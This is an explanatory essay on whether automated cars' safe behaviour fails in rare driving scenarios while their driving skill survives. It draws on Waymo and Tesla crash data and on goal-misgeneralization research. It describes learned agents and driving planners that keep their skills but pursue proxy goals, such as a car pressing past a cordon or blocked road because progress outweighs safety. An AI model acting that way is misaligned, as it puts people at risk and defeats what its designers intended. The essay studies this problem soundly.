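# Rare driving scenarios as evidence on whether safety generalizes less well than competence

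## What is a long-tail driving scenario, and why might safety fail there first?

A long-tail driving scenario is a kind of traffic situation that hardly appears in the data an automated car learns from, although such scenarios are common when taken together. Examples include an airplane on the road and a street that firefighters have closed with flares. Automated cars that have few serious crashes in ordinary traffic still fail in some of these situations. The car may lack driving skill, or its safe behaviour in particular may break down in unfamiliar surroundings, and these two problems need different fixes.

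By the end of December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 37.857 million miles in Los Angeles with no human at the controls (rider-only miles). Waymo reports a rate of 0.00 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles there, against 0.15 for human drivers on comparable streets. At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced between five and six such crashes. The comparison is Waymo's own, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. In the last days of December, a Waymo car, apparently with a passenger in the back, drove past road flares on Melrose Avenue and into a stretch that the fire department had blocked. Witnesses in ABC7's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025) said it stayed inside the closure for about ten minutes before it made a U-turn and left. The fire was very probably the one in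 LAFD's *KNOCKDOWN Structure Fire 12/29/2025 INC#1735* (2025), a building fire on Melrose Avenue that required 46 firefighters and a police detail for traffic control. Neither account mentions a collision, so an episode like this doesn't change the crash rate.

Waymo's car ran on an automated driving system (ADS), software and sensors that do the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human driver watching. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human must supervise, so its crashes involve the human too. It can be hard for bystanders to tell who is driving. *Driverless Vehicle Enters Incident Scene in San Antonio* (Nicol, 2026) reported that a person was behind the wheel when a Waymo crossed the barriers at a house fire in San Antonio in March 2026, that police ticketed that person, and that Waymo blamed human error. The incident therefore provides little evidence about an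 ADS, even though it looked like the one in Hollywood.

Every ADS has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which its developer built it. The domain limits where the car goes but does much less to limit what happens there. A familiar street can become a fire scene within minutes. The situations a system encounters in use can therefore differ from those in its training, which engineers call distribution shift. Long-tail scenarios are one source of this shift. Other sources, such as a new city or a first snowfall, need not be rare.

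### Why rare situations add up

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a standard research dataset. Motional, another robotaxi developer, went through 10,000 hours of human driving and kept 105 hours of long-tail scenes, about 1%. That share reflects what the company was looking for, so it doesn't measure how often unusual events occur. The scenes it kept are varied. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, lists pedestrians and cyclists who behave unexpectedly, vehicles that stall or drive the wrong way, emergency vehicles, bad weather and poor light, construction zones, debris, animals, and objects that fit no category.

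Odd scenes can be common as a group even when each kind is rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds and each turns up once in ten million miles. A developer could drive for years and hardly see any given kind twice, yet a car would meet one of the thousand every 10,000 miles on average. A large fleet also meets each kind more often than a single car does. In the four cities for which Waymo gave mileage both at the end of 2025 and in June 2026, its cars added about 92 million rider-only miles in six months. At that pace, something that happens once in a million miles happens to the fleet roughly every other day.

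Unusual driving situations keep arising, and they differ from one another. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks, and one of them, which was empty, caught fire (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*). In downtown Los Angeles, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through an intersection where police were making a high-risk arrest at 3:40 in the morning. In a statement included in ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA*, Waymo referred to "unusual events".

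The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, doesn't accept that description. It told developers in a July 2026 letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The two positions are compatible because fire scenes are rare per mile driven but routine for a city. A company whose cars cover half a million miles a day has to plan for how often they happen across the city.

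Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, claim that long-tail scenarios together dominate the safety risk of automated driving. They lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems to carmakers, and their essay promotes an in-house tool for finding such scenes. They offer no measurement to support the claim. It is still reasonable, because as a car gets better at common situations, a larger share of its remaining failures must come from uncommon ones.

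### From sensing to control

An ADS turns sensor readings into movement in stages. Perception uses camera, radar and laser data to build a picture of lanes, signs, objects and people. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. In a typical modular design, trained neural networks do most of the perception and prediction. Planning tends to mix learned proposals with hand-written rules, such as stopping at a red light or keeping a minimum gap, and control is mostly conventional engineering. An end-to-end design replaces much of this with one large network that takes in images and outputs a path.

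Each arrangement has a different problem with rare scenarios. Kannan points out that there are too many odd cases to write a rule for each one. He also warns that some end-to-end systems lack the intermediate guardrails a car needs before it can operate without a human in the driver's seat. Both remarks come from a company with a dataset to promote, but both views are common in the industry.

To respond correctly to the flares on Melrose Avenue, the car's perception system has to detect small bright objects on the asphalt. Some part of the system then has to infer from them that the road is closed, although no lane marking or map entry will confirm it. The planner has to give the closure priority over the route to the passenger's destination. A fault at any of these stages puts the car inside the cordon, so a witness couldn't tell which stage had failed.

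Researchers disagree about which stage is the weak one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate their method with a perception fault, a detector that underrates a person whose legs or head are hidden. Wagner and colleagues hold that decision-making is the bottleneck. They used recorded rare scenes to test "reasoning models", which output a written description of the scene and the actions to take before they produce a path. Depending on the model, at least one written action differed from the path in 50 to 97% of scenes, and the written action was usually the better one. For example, a model might write that the lane ahead is closed and the car will slow down, then produce a path that keeps the same speed. But scrambling the written reasoning changed the paths only a little, so the text may have had little to do with how the path was produced. The mismatches therefore may not show that the models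 had the right information and failed to use it. These were also research models tested on recorded clips, so the results may not carry over to cars in service.

### Skill that survives while the aim goes wrong

The hypothesis under test is that safe behaviour may fail under distribution shift while competence survives. Competence is the ability to complete a feasible driving task by making progress and carrying out manoeuvres. Safety means staying within limits on harm and obeying traffic rules, even when doing so reduces progress.

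The idea comes from work on video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained software agents by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. In their game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still ran and jumped through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but not the aim its designers had rewarded.

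Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their formal test compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the new environment: an agent that pursues some reward, or a "device" that follows a policy nobody has optimised for any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the behaviour earns little true reward but the agent explanation fits it better on average, that is, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, gives a simpler definition, in which the agent behaves everywhere as if it maximised some other reward $R'$, but this coincides with maximising the true reward $R$ only in training.

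For safety to fail before competence, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and it must contain a proxy that matches the true aim during training but not later. In CoinRun, the proxy was "move right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That result is less encouraging for cars, because any single long-tail scenario makes up far less than 2% of driving.

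Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tightened the definition to require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting with a small amount of further tuning. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when its view was turned upside down, which was a capability failure. When the expert was replaced by a guide that took the wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though it could see them.

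This distinction affects how to repair a failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world will respond. Improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the system's measure of success is wrong, it will also plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. For a car, the equivalent would be improving the traffic predictions used by a planner that gives closed roads too little weight.

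None of this work was about driving, and none of it shows that safety in particular is what fails. In one of the experiments, a grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent instead stayed too cautious, and its progress suffered. It gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields for protection. After training on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples even when the monsters were gone. The parallel in driving would be a car that stays put after the danger has passed.

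### Reasons to expect safety to fail first, and a reason for doubt

To get from "the aim may go wrong" to "safety may go wrong" takes further argument, and there are two reasons on offer.

One reason safety might fail first in rare scenes is that dangerous outcomes are rare in training. Most learning methods reduce the average error over all examples, roughly $(1-p)\,\ell_{\text{common}} + p\,\ell_{\text{rare}}$, where $p$ is the share of rare scenes and each $\ell$ is the error on that kind of scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. If that scene makes up one ten-millionth of the data and the system gets it wrong every time, with an error of 1, it adds only 0.0000001 to the average. A barely visible improvement in ordinary lane-keeping reduces the average by more than that. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that safety would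 fail before skill. A scene that is rare for safety is equally rare for skill, so on this argument alone one would expect the car to drive badly in every respect when it meets one.

The other reason does separate safety from competence. Progress matters at every moment of a drive, while a given safety limit matters only occasionally. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be simpler than the true aim, or denser, meaning that feedback on them comes more often. "Continue along the route unless something blocks the way" is both simpler and denser than proper driving. It matches proper driving nearly all the time, but it would take a car past a line of flares if the road behind them was open. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a related shortcut, in which a system decides whether to stop or go from what the surrounding drivers do. That cue is missing on an empty street at night. These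 arguments apply to the learned parts of a car. A hand-written rule cannot weaken for lack of examples, though it can fail to trigger when perception misses the flares, or be overridden by another rule.

Safety may not fail first, because avoiding collisions is part of driving well. The game studies treat avoiding hazards as part of competence. Langosco and colleagues introduce their subject with an agent that keeps avoiding obstacles while heading for the wrong place, and they count an agent that dies or gets stuck as a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues list "dodging monsters" among the skills. NHTSA called the trouble at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", and its plans in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* include "National Competency Standards" for automated vehicles. If safety is mostly a form of competence, it cannot generalize much worse than competence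 does.

Safety might still generalize less well than competence in some scenarios. Learning to make progress also teaches a car to avoid most crashes, because it cannot get far if it hits other cars. It may not teach the car to respect flares, because the car can drive a very long way without doing so. If the hypothesis holds anywhere, it should hold for limits that hinder progress and that a car can usually break without immediate consequence, such as a closed street or the stop arm of a school bus.

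That leaves three explanations for a case like Melrose Avenue. A general competence gap means the car lacked driving ability that the scene required, which would hurt its progress as well as its safety. Safety-specific fragility means safe behaviour broke down under the shift while the ability to drive remained. A priority error means the car had the information and skill it needed but put the wrong aim or rule first, which can happen as easily in hand-written code as in a trained network. The U-turn suggests the car could still manoeuvre, but the ten minutes before it may mean that for a while the car could not find a way out. ABC7's account fits all three explanations, and choosing between them would require a record of what the car detected and how its planner ranked the options.

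## How can a safety-specific failure be told from a general lack of competence?

Choosing between the three explanations requires separate measures of competence and safety. Competence can be measured by the share of trips a car completes, counting only trips that a good driver could complete. A car that waits behind a fire engine parked across the only lane isn't showing a lack of skill, so that trip shouldn't count. The measure of safety is the number of collisions and broken traffic rules per trip or per mile, and it must include situations where the car can't get through without breaking a rule.

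Simulator studies often combine safety and competence in a single score. The driving score, for instance, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a combined score can hide. The study put a "guard" between a trained driving network, TFv6, and the controls, without changing the network. The guard checks each command against five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

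On simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points, because the guard mostly acts by slowing the car. The car therefore became safer and slower, but neither the driving score nor the success rate shows this on its own. The driving score improved by 0.6%, and the success rate, the share of routes completed in time with no counted infraction, improved by 15%.

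With progress and harm apart, the three explanations make different predictions:

| | General competence gap | Safety-specific fragility | Priority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets worse? | Completion and safety together | Safety; completion holds up where the road is passable | Safety, where it conflicts with progress; completion holds up or even improves |
| Did the car perceive the hazard? | Often not, or too late | Sometimes; it may miss the warning cue and still read the road well | Yes |
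| Would a more capable car be safer? | Yes | Only if the new ability covers the cue or the safe response | Not until the priorities change; it could be less safe |

The last two columns overlap. Safety-specific fragility is a pattern in results, and priority errors within individual decisions can cause it. A fleet that made many priority errors in unfamiliar scenes would therefore show safety-specific fragility. Priority errors can also occur without distribution shift, since a rule that is given too little weight can be overridden even on an ordinary street.

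A priority error also doesn't require the car to want anything. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by whether a system's behaviour fits some goal other than the intended one, and they leave open whether the system represents that goal internally. They call the definition provisional, partly because there is no settled account of what it means for a model to have a capability. The same problem arises with cars, since "able to stop for a closed road" could mean that the brakes work, that the car has stopped at closed roads before, or that it would do so after a little more training.

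### Tracing one incident

The most direct test is to trace a single failure through the car's software. An investigator checks whether the car detected the hazard, predicted its motion correctly, and had a safe action available, and which of the car's objectives determined the outcome. The earliest stage that went wrong is the first candidate for the cause.

Some planners make the later questions fairly easy to answer, because they generate several candidate paths, give each a cost and pick the cheapest. In simplified form the cost might be

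$$J = w_d \cdot \text{delay} + w_r \cdot \text{risk} + w_v \cdot \text{rule violation},$$

where the weights $w$ express how much each item matters. Suppose such a car drives into a closed street. If the log has almost no risk or violation against that path, the car did not register what the closure meant. If the log contains no path that stops short of the closure, the car had no safe option to choose. But if a stopping path was on the list, with the right risk and violation values for both paths, and it lost because delay weighed more, the failure was a priority error.

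End-to-end networks produce no such list, so researchers have to rely on side outputs, such as the boxes that some networks draw around the objects they detect. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of simulated rare scenarios, includes two failures by one network, TransFuser++. In one, the network drew a box around a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. In the other, an obstacle was clearly visible in the laser data, but the network drew no box around it and failed to avoid it.

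The second trace is a perception failure. The first suggests a priority error but doesn't prove one. TransFuser++ learns to draw boxes as an auxiliary task alongside planning, so it can draw a correct box even if that information never reaches the part of the network that sets the speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the true position of every object from the simulator, and it too failed at fully blocked roads. Poor sensing can't explain PlanT's failure, but that doesn't show that PlanT put progress ahead of safety, because it may never have learned to stop for an unfamiliar row of obstacles. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame overfitting to the sizes and positions of objects in its training data.

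Langosco and colleagues warn that goals and capabilities are much harder to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns to reproduce given answers, than in reinforcement learning, where an explicit reward lets researchers define the two separately. Many driving networks, including TFv6, learn by imitating a demonstrator, without a reward that an investigator could compare with their behaviour.

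An intervention can provide more evidence than outputs alone. The guard on TFv6 uses the network's own detections, map and planned path, as well as the car's radar returns. It roughly halved two kinds of collision, so the car's signals must already have contained much of the information needed to avoid them, and the learned planner had not acted on it. This is evidence against missing information being the whole explanation. It doesn't establish a priority error, though, because the guard also brakes for solid radar returns that the detector hasn't recognised as any kind of object. The comparison is also weakened by a difference in sources, since the unguarded results come from a public leaderboard and the guarded results come from the researchers' own runs.

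A trace explains one incident, and the stage that fails in that incident need not be the stage that fails most often. If $m$ is the chance that a car overlooks a hazard, the chance of a crash is

$$P(\text{crash}) = m\,c_{\text{missed}} + (1-m)\,c_{\text{seen}},$$

where each $c$ is the chance of a crash once the car has missed or seen the hazard. To take invented figures, let a car overlook one hazard in 1,000 and crash into half of those it overlooks, but into only 1% of those it sees. About 95% of its crashes then involve hazards it had seen, simply because it sees nearly all of them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reached the same kind of result in a mathematical risk model: the failure rate of the driving policy after correct detection dominated overall safety, and perception failures mattered much less.

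That result depends on perception failures being uncommon, as they were in the settings chosen for the model. In a rare scene, the car may miss far more hazards. If $m$ in the invented case rises from 0.1% to 10%, about 85% of crashes involve hazards the car missed. A developer could therefore learn from routine driving that decisions are the weak point and wrongly assume the same is true in rare scenes.

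### Comparing matched situations

A second approach is to put the same car in two situations that differ only in the rare element, and measure progress and harm in each. Fail2Drive does this with paired simulator routes. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards such as a collapsed road surface into real camera images from the nuScenes dataset. They ran seven planners on 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, and measured how far the planned path moved and, separately, whether the car's outline would enter the danger zone.

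The planners reacted to hazards, but not necessarily safely. Impromptu VLA changed its path more than any other planner, yet 79% of its new paths still entered the danger zone. ST-P3 changed its path considerably less, and the figure was similar, at 78%. A study that measured only planners' responses to a hazard would have rated Impromptu VLA best.

ExceptionDrive's evidence comes from planned paths that no car drove, so a planner had no chance to correct itself a second later. It also doesn't measure whether the new path would have got the car to its destination, so its results fit a general competence gap and safety-specific fragility equally well. Telling the two apart requires measuring both safety and whether the car would reach its destination, on both halves of each pair.

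Matched runs also need repeating. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with the same traffic settings. They got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged. A single pair of runs, one with a rare element and one without, could therefore differ greatly in score even if the rare element had no effect.

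### An invented example

Even with plenty of matched trips and separate measures, the comparison can give opposite answers. In an invented example, a car completes 990 of 1,000 routine trips, and one trip ends in a collision. It completes 940 of 1,000 trips with a rare element, and ten end in collisions.

Comparing the 5% fall in completion with the tenfold rise in collisions makes safety look far more fragile than competence, because one is a change in successes and the other a change in failures. If completion is also measured by its failures, non-completion has risen sixfold, from 10 trips to 60. In percentage points, completion has fallen by more than safety, 5 against 0.9.

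| Scale | Change in completion | Change in collisions | Which got worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.0 fewer completed | 0.9 more collisions | Completion |
| Relative change in good outcomes | 5.1% fewer completed trips | 0.9% fewer collision-free trips | Completion |
| Ratio of failures | 6 times as many | 10 times as many | Safety |
| Lost margin, in standard deviations | 0.77 | 0.76 | Neither |

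The last row assumes that a trip fails when some error exceeds the car's margin, and that these errors follow a bell curve. One failure in 1,000 then corresponds to a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, one in 100 to 2.33, and six in 100 to 1.55. The rare element therefore reduces the car's margin by almost the same amount on both measures. A uniform decline in driving would produce all of these numbers, including the tenfold rise in collisions, without any safety-specific failure.

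Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group than another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if both the treatment and the group characteristic affect the outcome, the treatment's effect will differ between groups on at least one of the two usual scales, differences or ratios. A researcher who chooses the scale afterwards can therefore always find a difference. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, accordingly makes choosing the scale part of stating the question, before any statistical analysis.

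The right scale depends on the purpose. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders in children, recommends differences for public health, where the number of extra cases matters, and ratios for its own theory, in which risks act in successive stages. By the same reasoning, a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis would look at the difference, which is nine extra collisions per 1,000 unusual trips. An engineer looking for the cause needs a theory of how failures arise before concluding much from any of the four rows.

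This difficulty has appeared in published work, though not on driving. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports a "safety generalization gap" in software trained to manage blood sugar for one simulated patient and tested on others. With one typical training method, the time patients spent in the healthy range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, a relative drop of 12%, while an index of clinical risk rose by 40%. Whether safety seems to have suffered more depends on how the time is counted, because time outside the healthy range rose from 12.7% to 23.3%, an increase of 83%, which is larger than the rise in risk. Both measures also come from the same blood sugar readings, so neither tests competence separately from safety.

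Whether each trip was possible matters more than the choice of scale, so it is the first thing to establish. In the invented data, 50 of the 1,000 unusual trips ended unfinished without a collision. Suppose that the road really was closed in 45 of those, so the car was right not to complete them. It then completed 940 of 955 possible trips, or 98.4%. Completion has now fallen by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the 0.9-point rise in collisions, and non-completion has risen by about half while collisions have risen tenfold. Safety has now worsened more than competence on all four scales. Ordinary fleet statistics seldom record whether a trip was possible.

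### What else distorts the comparison

Safety is harder to measure than competence because it depends on a handful of events rather than an average over many trips. With one collision in one group and ten in the other, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.4 to more than 400, compared with about 3 to 12 for the sixfold rise in non-completion. The invented trips therefore can't show that collisions rose by more than non-completion, even if everyone agreed to compare ratios. Telling a tenfold rise from a sixfold one would take well over 10,000 trips of each kind, and rare scenes are hard to collect in such numbers.

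Uneven reporting makes matters worse, because far more people notice a car that hits something than one that hesitates on a quiet street and then gives up. If all ten collisions in the unusual trips became public, but only five of the 50 harmless failures did, two-thirds of the known failures would be harmful, compared with one-sixth of all failures. Anyone relying on news stories would conclude that unfamiliar situations make these cars dangerous, although most failures in this example are harmless stops.

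Collision and completion rates are also linked. A collision usually ends the trip, so it counts against both safety and completion. A single perception error can worsen both, because a car that misjudges the position of a parked lorry may scrape it on one trip and refuse to pass it on the next. If collisions rise and completion falls, the cause may therefore be one fault in perception rather than a broad lack of driving ability, and that fault would need a narrower repair.

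### Making the car more capable

A third test is to improve the car's competence and see whether it has fewer collisions. This partly avoids the problem of scales, because it only requires knowing whether collisions go up or down. They should go down if the cause is a general competence gap. If the cause is a priority error, greater competence should help little or, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns, even do harm.

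Bulat and colleagues give an example from a simulated warehouse robot. They trained its navigation network further on demonstrations, then tested it in aisles narrowed by stacks of cartons, which that training had not included. Before the extra training, the robot got cleanly through 11 of the 35 gaps that were wide enough and stopped at all 15 that were too narrow. Afterwards, it got through all 35 of the wide gaps but drove into the obstacle at all 15 of the narrow ones.

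The original robot waited in front of nearly every gap narrower than 1.8 metres, including many it could have used. Its perfect record at the blocked gaps may therefore have come more from a general tendency to wait than from any judgement about width, so the result does not clearly show that safety collapsed while skill improved. Demonstrations also teach more than skill, since a network that imitates successful passages may learn to go ahead at any gap. A cleaner experiment would improve one ability, such as the range at which a car detects objects, and leave its planner unchanged.

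Researchers who study human drivers have faced the same question for longer. According to earlier studies cited in *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, young people report fewer errors but more deliberate violations as they gain experience. A review of driver education discussed in *Learning to Drive Safely* estimated that conventional courses probably reduce crashes by 0 to 5% over the first 6 to 12 months, and recommended more attention to attitudes and risk-taking.

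*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned randomised trial that treats skill and safety as separate outcomes in new teenage drivers. Its hypothesis is that behind-the-wheel lessons will improve licence examination results more, while an alternative programme aimed at the common causes of teenage crashes will reduce crash risk more. If so, a driver's skill and safety can respond differently to the same training. The finding wouldn't transfer directly to software, which doesn't speed for excitement as some teenagers do.

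### When the only correct act is to wait

A sceptic can accept all three tests and still object that, in driving, a safety failure is just a lack of competence. If avoiding collisions is part of driving well, a car that drives into a closed street is driving badly, and no car can be unsafe but competent.

The objection is fair for most collisions, but it has trouble with cases in which nobody could get through. Bulat and colleagues built one by moving two parked cars together until they closed the road. No amount of steering skill helps there, and the only manoeuvre required is braking to a halt, which is about the simplest thing a car does. In one pair of runs at the fully closed road, TFv6 stopped and received a driving score of 39.1. BridgeDrive, another driving network, pushed past the parked cars and received 54.5. The higher mark went to the worse decision because BridgeDrive covered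 more of the route. (Averaged over all the blocked widths, BridgeDrive scored slightly lower than the networks that always stopped, so the score does not reward pushing through every time.)

At a blocked road, a car cannot go any further without hitting something, so a safe car stops. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a car attempts a passage separately from whether it gets through without contact.

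The sceptic can reasonably answer that recognising a blocked road is itself a skill. A car that misjudges a gap by ten centimetres and scrapes through has made an error of competence, however unsafe the result. The closed road therefore shows that there is a real difference between safety failures and competence failures, but a car's failure there doesn't show on its own which kind occurred. To tell, an investigator has to find out whether the car detected that it could not pass.

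A safety-specific failure can also lead to a failure of competence within the same incident. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that in real settings the wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability, because a system that pursues it ends up in situations it can't handle. A car that gives too little weight to a cordon may drive in without difficulty and then lack the skill to get out from among the hoses and fire engines. On Melrose Avenue, the decision to pass the flares and the ten minutes inside the closure may need separate explanations.

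## What do crash records show about routine and rare driving?

Crash records are the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. They cover the harm done over all the miles a fleet drives, nearly all of them ordinary. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer). That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

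Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash risk varies within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The benchmarks range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

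People don't report every crash to the police, but federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by about 1.47 (1/0.68) to compensate. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

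### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by lowering the robotaxi crash count instead of raising the human one. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and released it as a preprint. They read the written crash accounts that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 159 of the 736 crashes (22%) met that standard.

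Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, which is 68% lower. For crashes with an injury, the two studies can be set side by side:

| | Waymo's own comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
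| How it handles unreported human crashes | Raises the human count | Leaves out minor robotaxi crashes |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The rates in the last column are less than half of Waymo's own, but the difference between Waymo and human drivers is almost the same. This is good evidence that Waymo's advantage in everyday driving doesn't depend on one method of counting. Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, because both use mileage that the company supplies.

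The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more within a single city. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap. The gap may also be smaller because the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

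Austin was the one city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, with 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. The Waymo rate comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.25.

Empty cars account for part of Waymo's advantage on injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. So most of the advantage must come from fewer or milder crashes.

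### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Researchers need mileage to calculate crash rates, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage in the years Teoh and colleagues studied. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, but these counts can't be converted into rates.

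Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 5 million km (about 3.1 million miles) to October 2026, with no injuries and no airbag deployments. According to the Russian-language article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over that distance. If those estimates are right, the clean record is unlikely to be luck. The chance of no events is $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000, when nine are expected, and about 2% when four are expected.

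The accuracy of the estimates depends on where the cars drove. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that the service keeps to low-speed streets and parking lots, and that the mileage excludes trips with a safety monitor on board. A human benchmark that includes faster roads would make Tesla look better than it is. Tesla's claim that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer than a human driver is separate because it concerns a driver-assistance product.

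Earlier figures for Tesla's robotaxis looked much worse. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January, which it called eight times the human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles. That multiple depends heavily on how crashes are counted. The human figure appears to count crashes rather than vehicles in crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, which lowers the multiple to about five. If only 22% of Tesla's reports were serious enough for a person to call the police, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate. The share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025.

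Most of the crashes happen at low speed. In 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In one crash, a car with a passenger on board drove over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and off a curb at up to 3 mph. That looks like a lapse in basic driving ability, though it would not affect an injury rate.

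### What a low total can hide

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies automated-vehicle safety, objects to judging automated cars by total deaths. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has just run a red light. Few people would call those cars safe, even though they would save 30,000 lives a year. He calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots" and suggests looking for them in floodwater, closed construction areas and emergency scenes.

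The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers a similar objection in Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). It argues that robotaxis may make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into a flood, but also avoid many that people do make. On this view, safety depends on how often each happens, and Waymo's serious crashes are 80 to 90% less frequent than human drivers'. Waymo similarly argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle rare situations. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly meets pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights.

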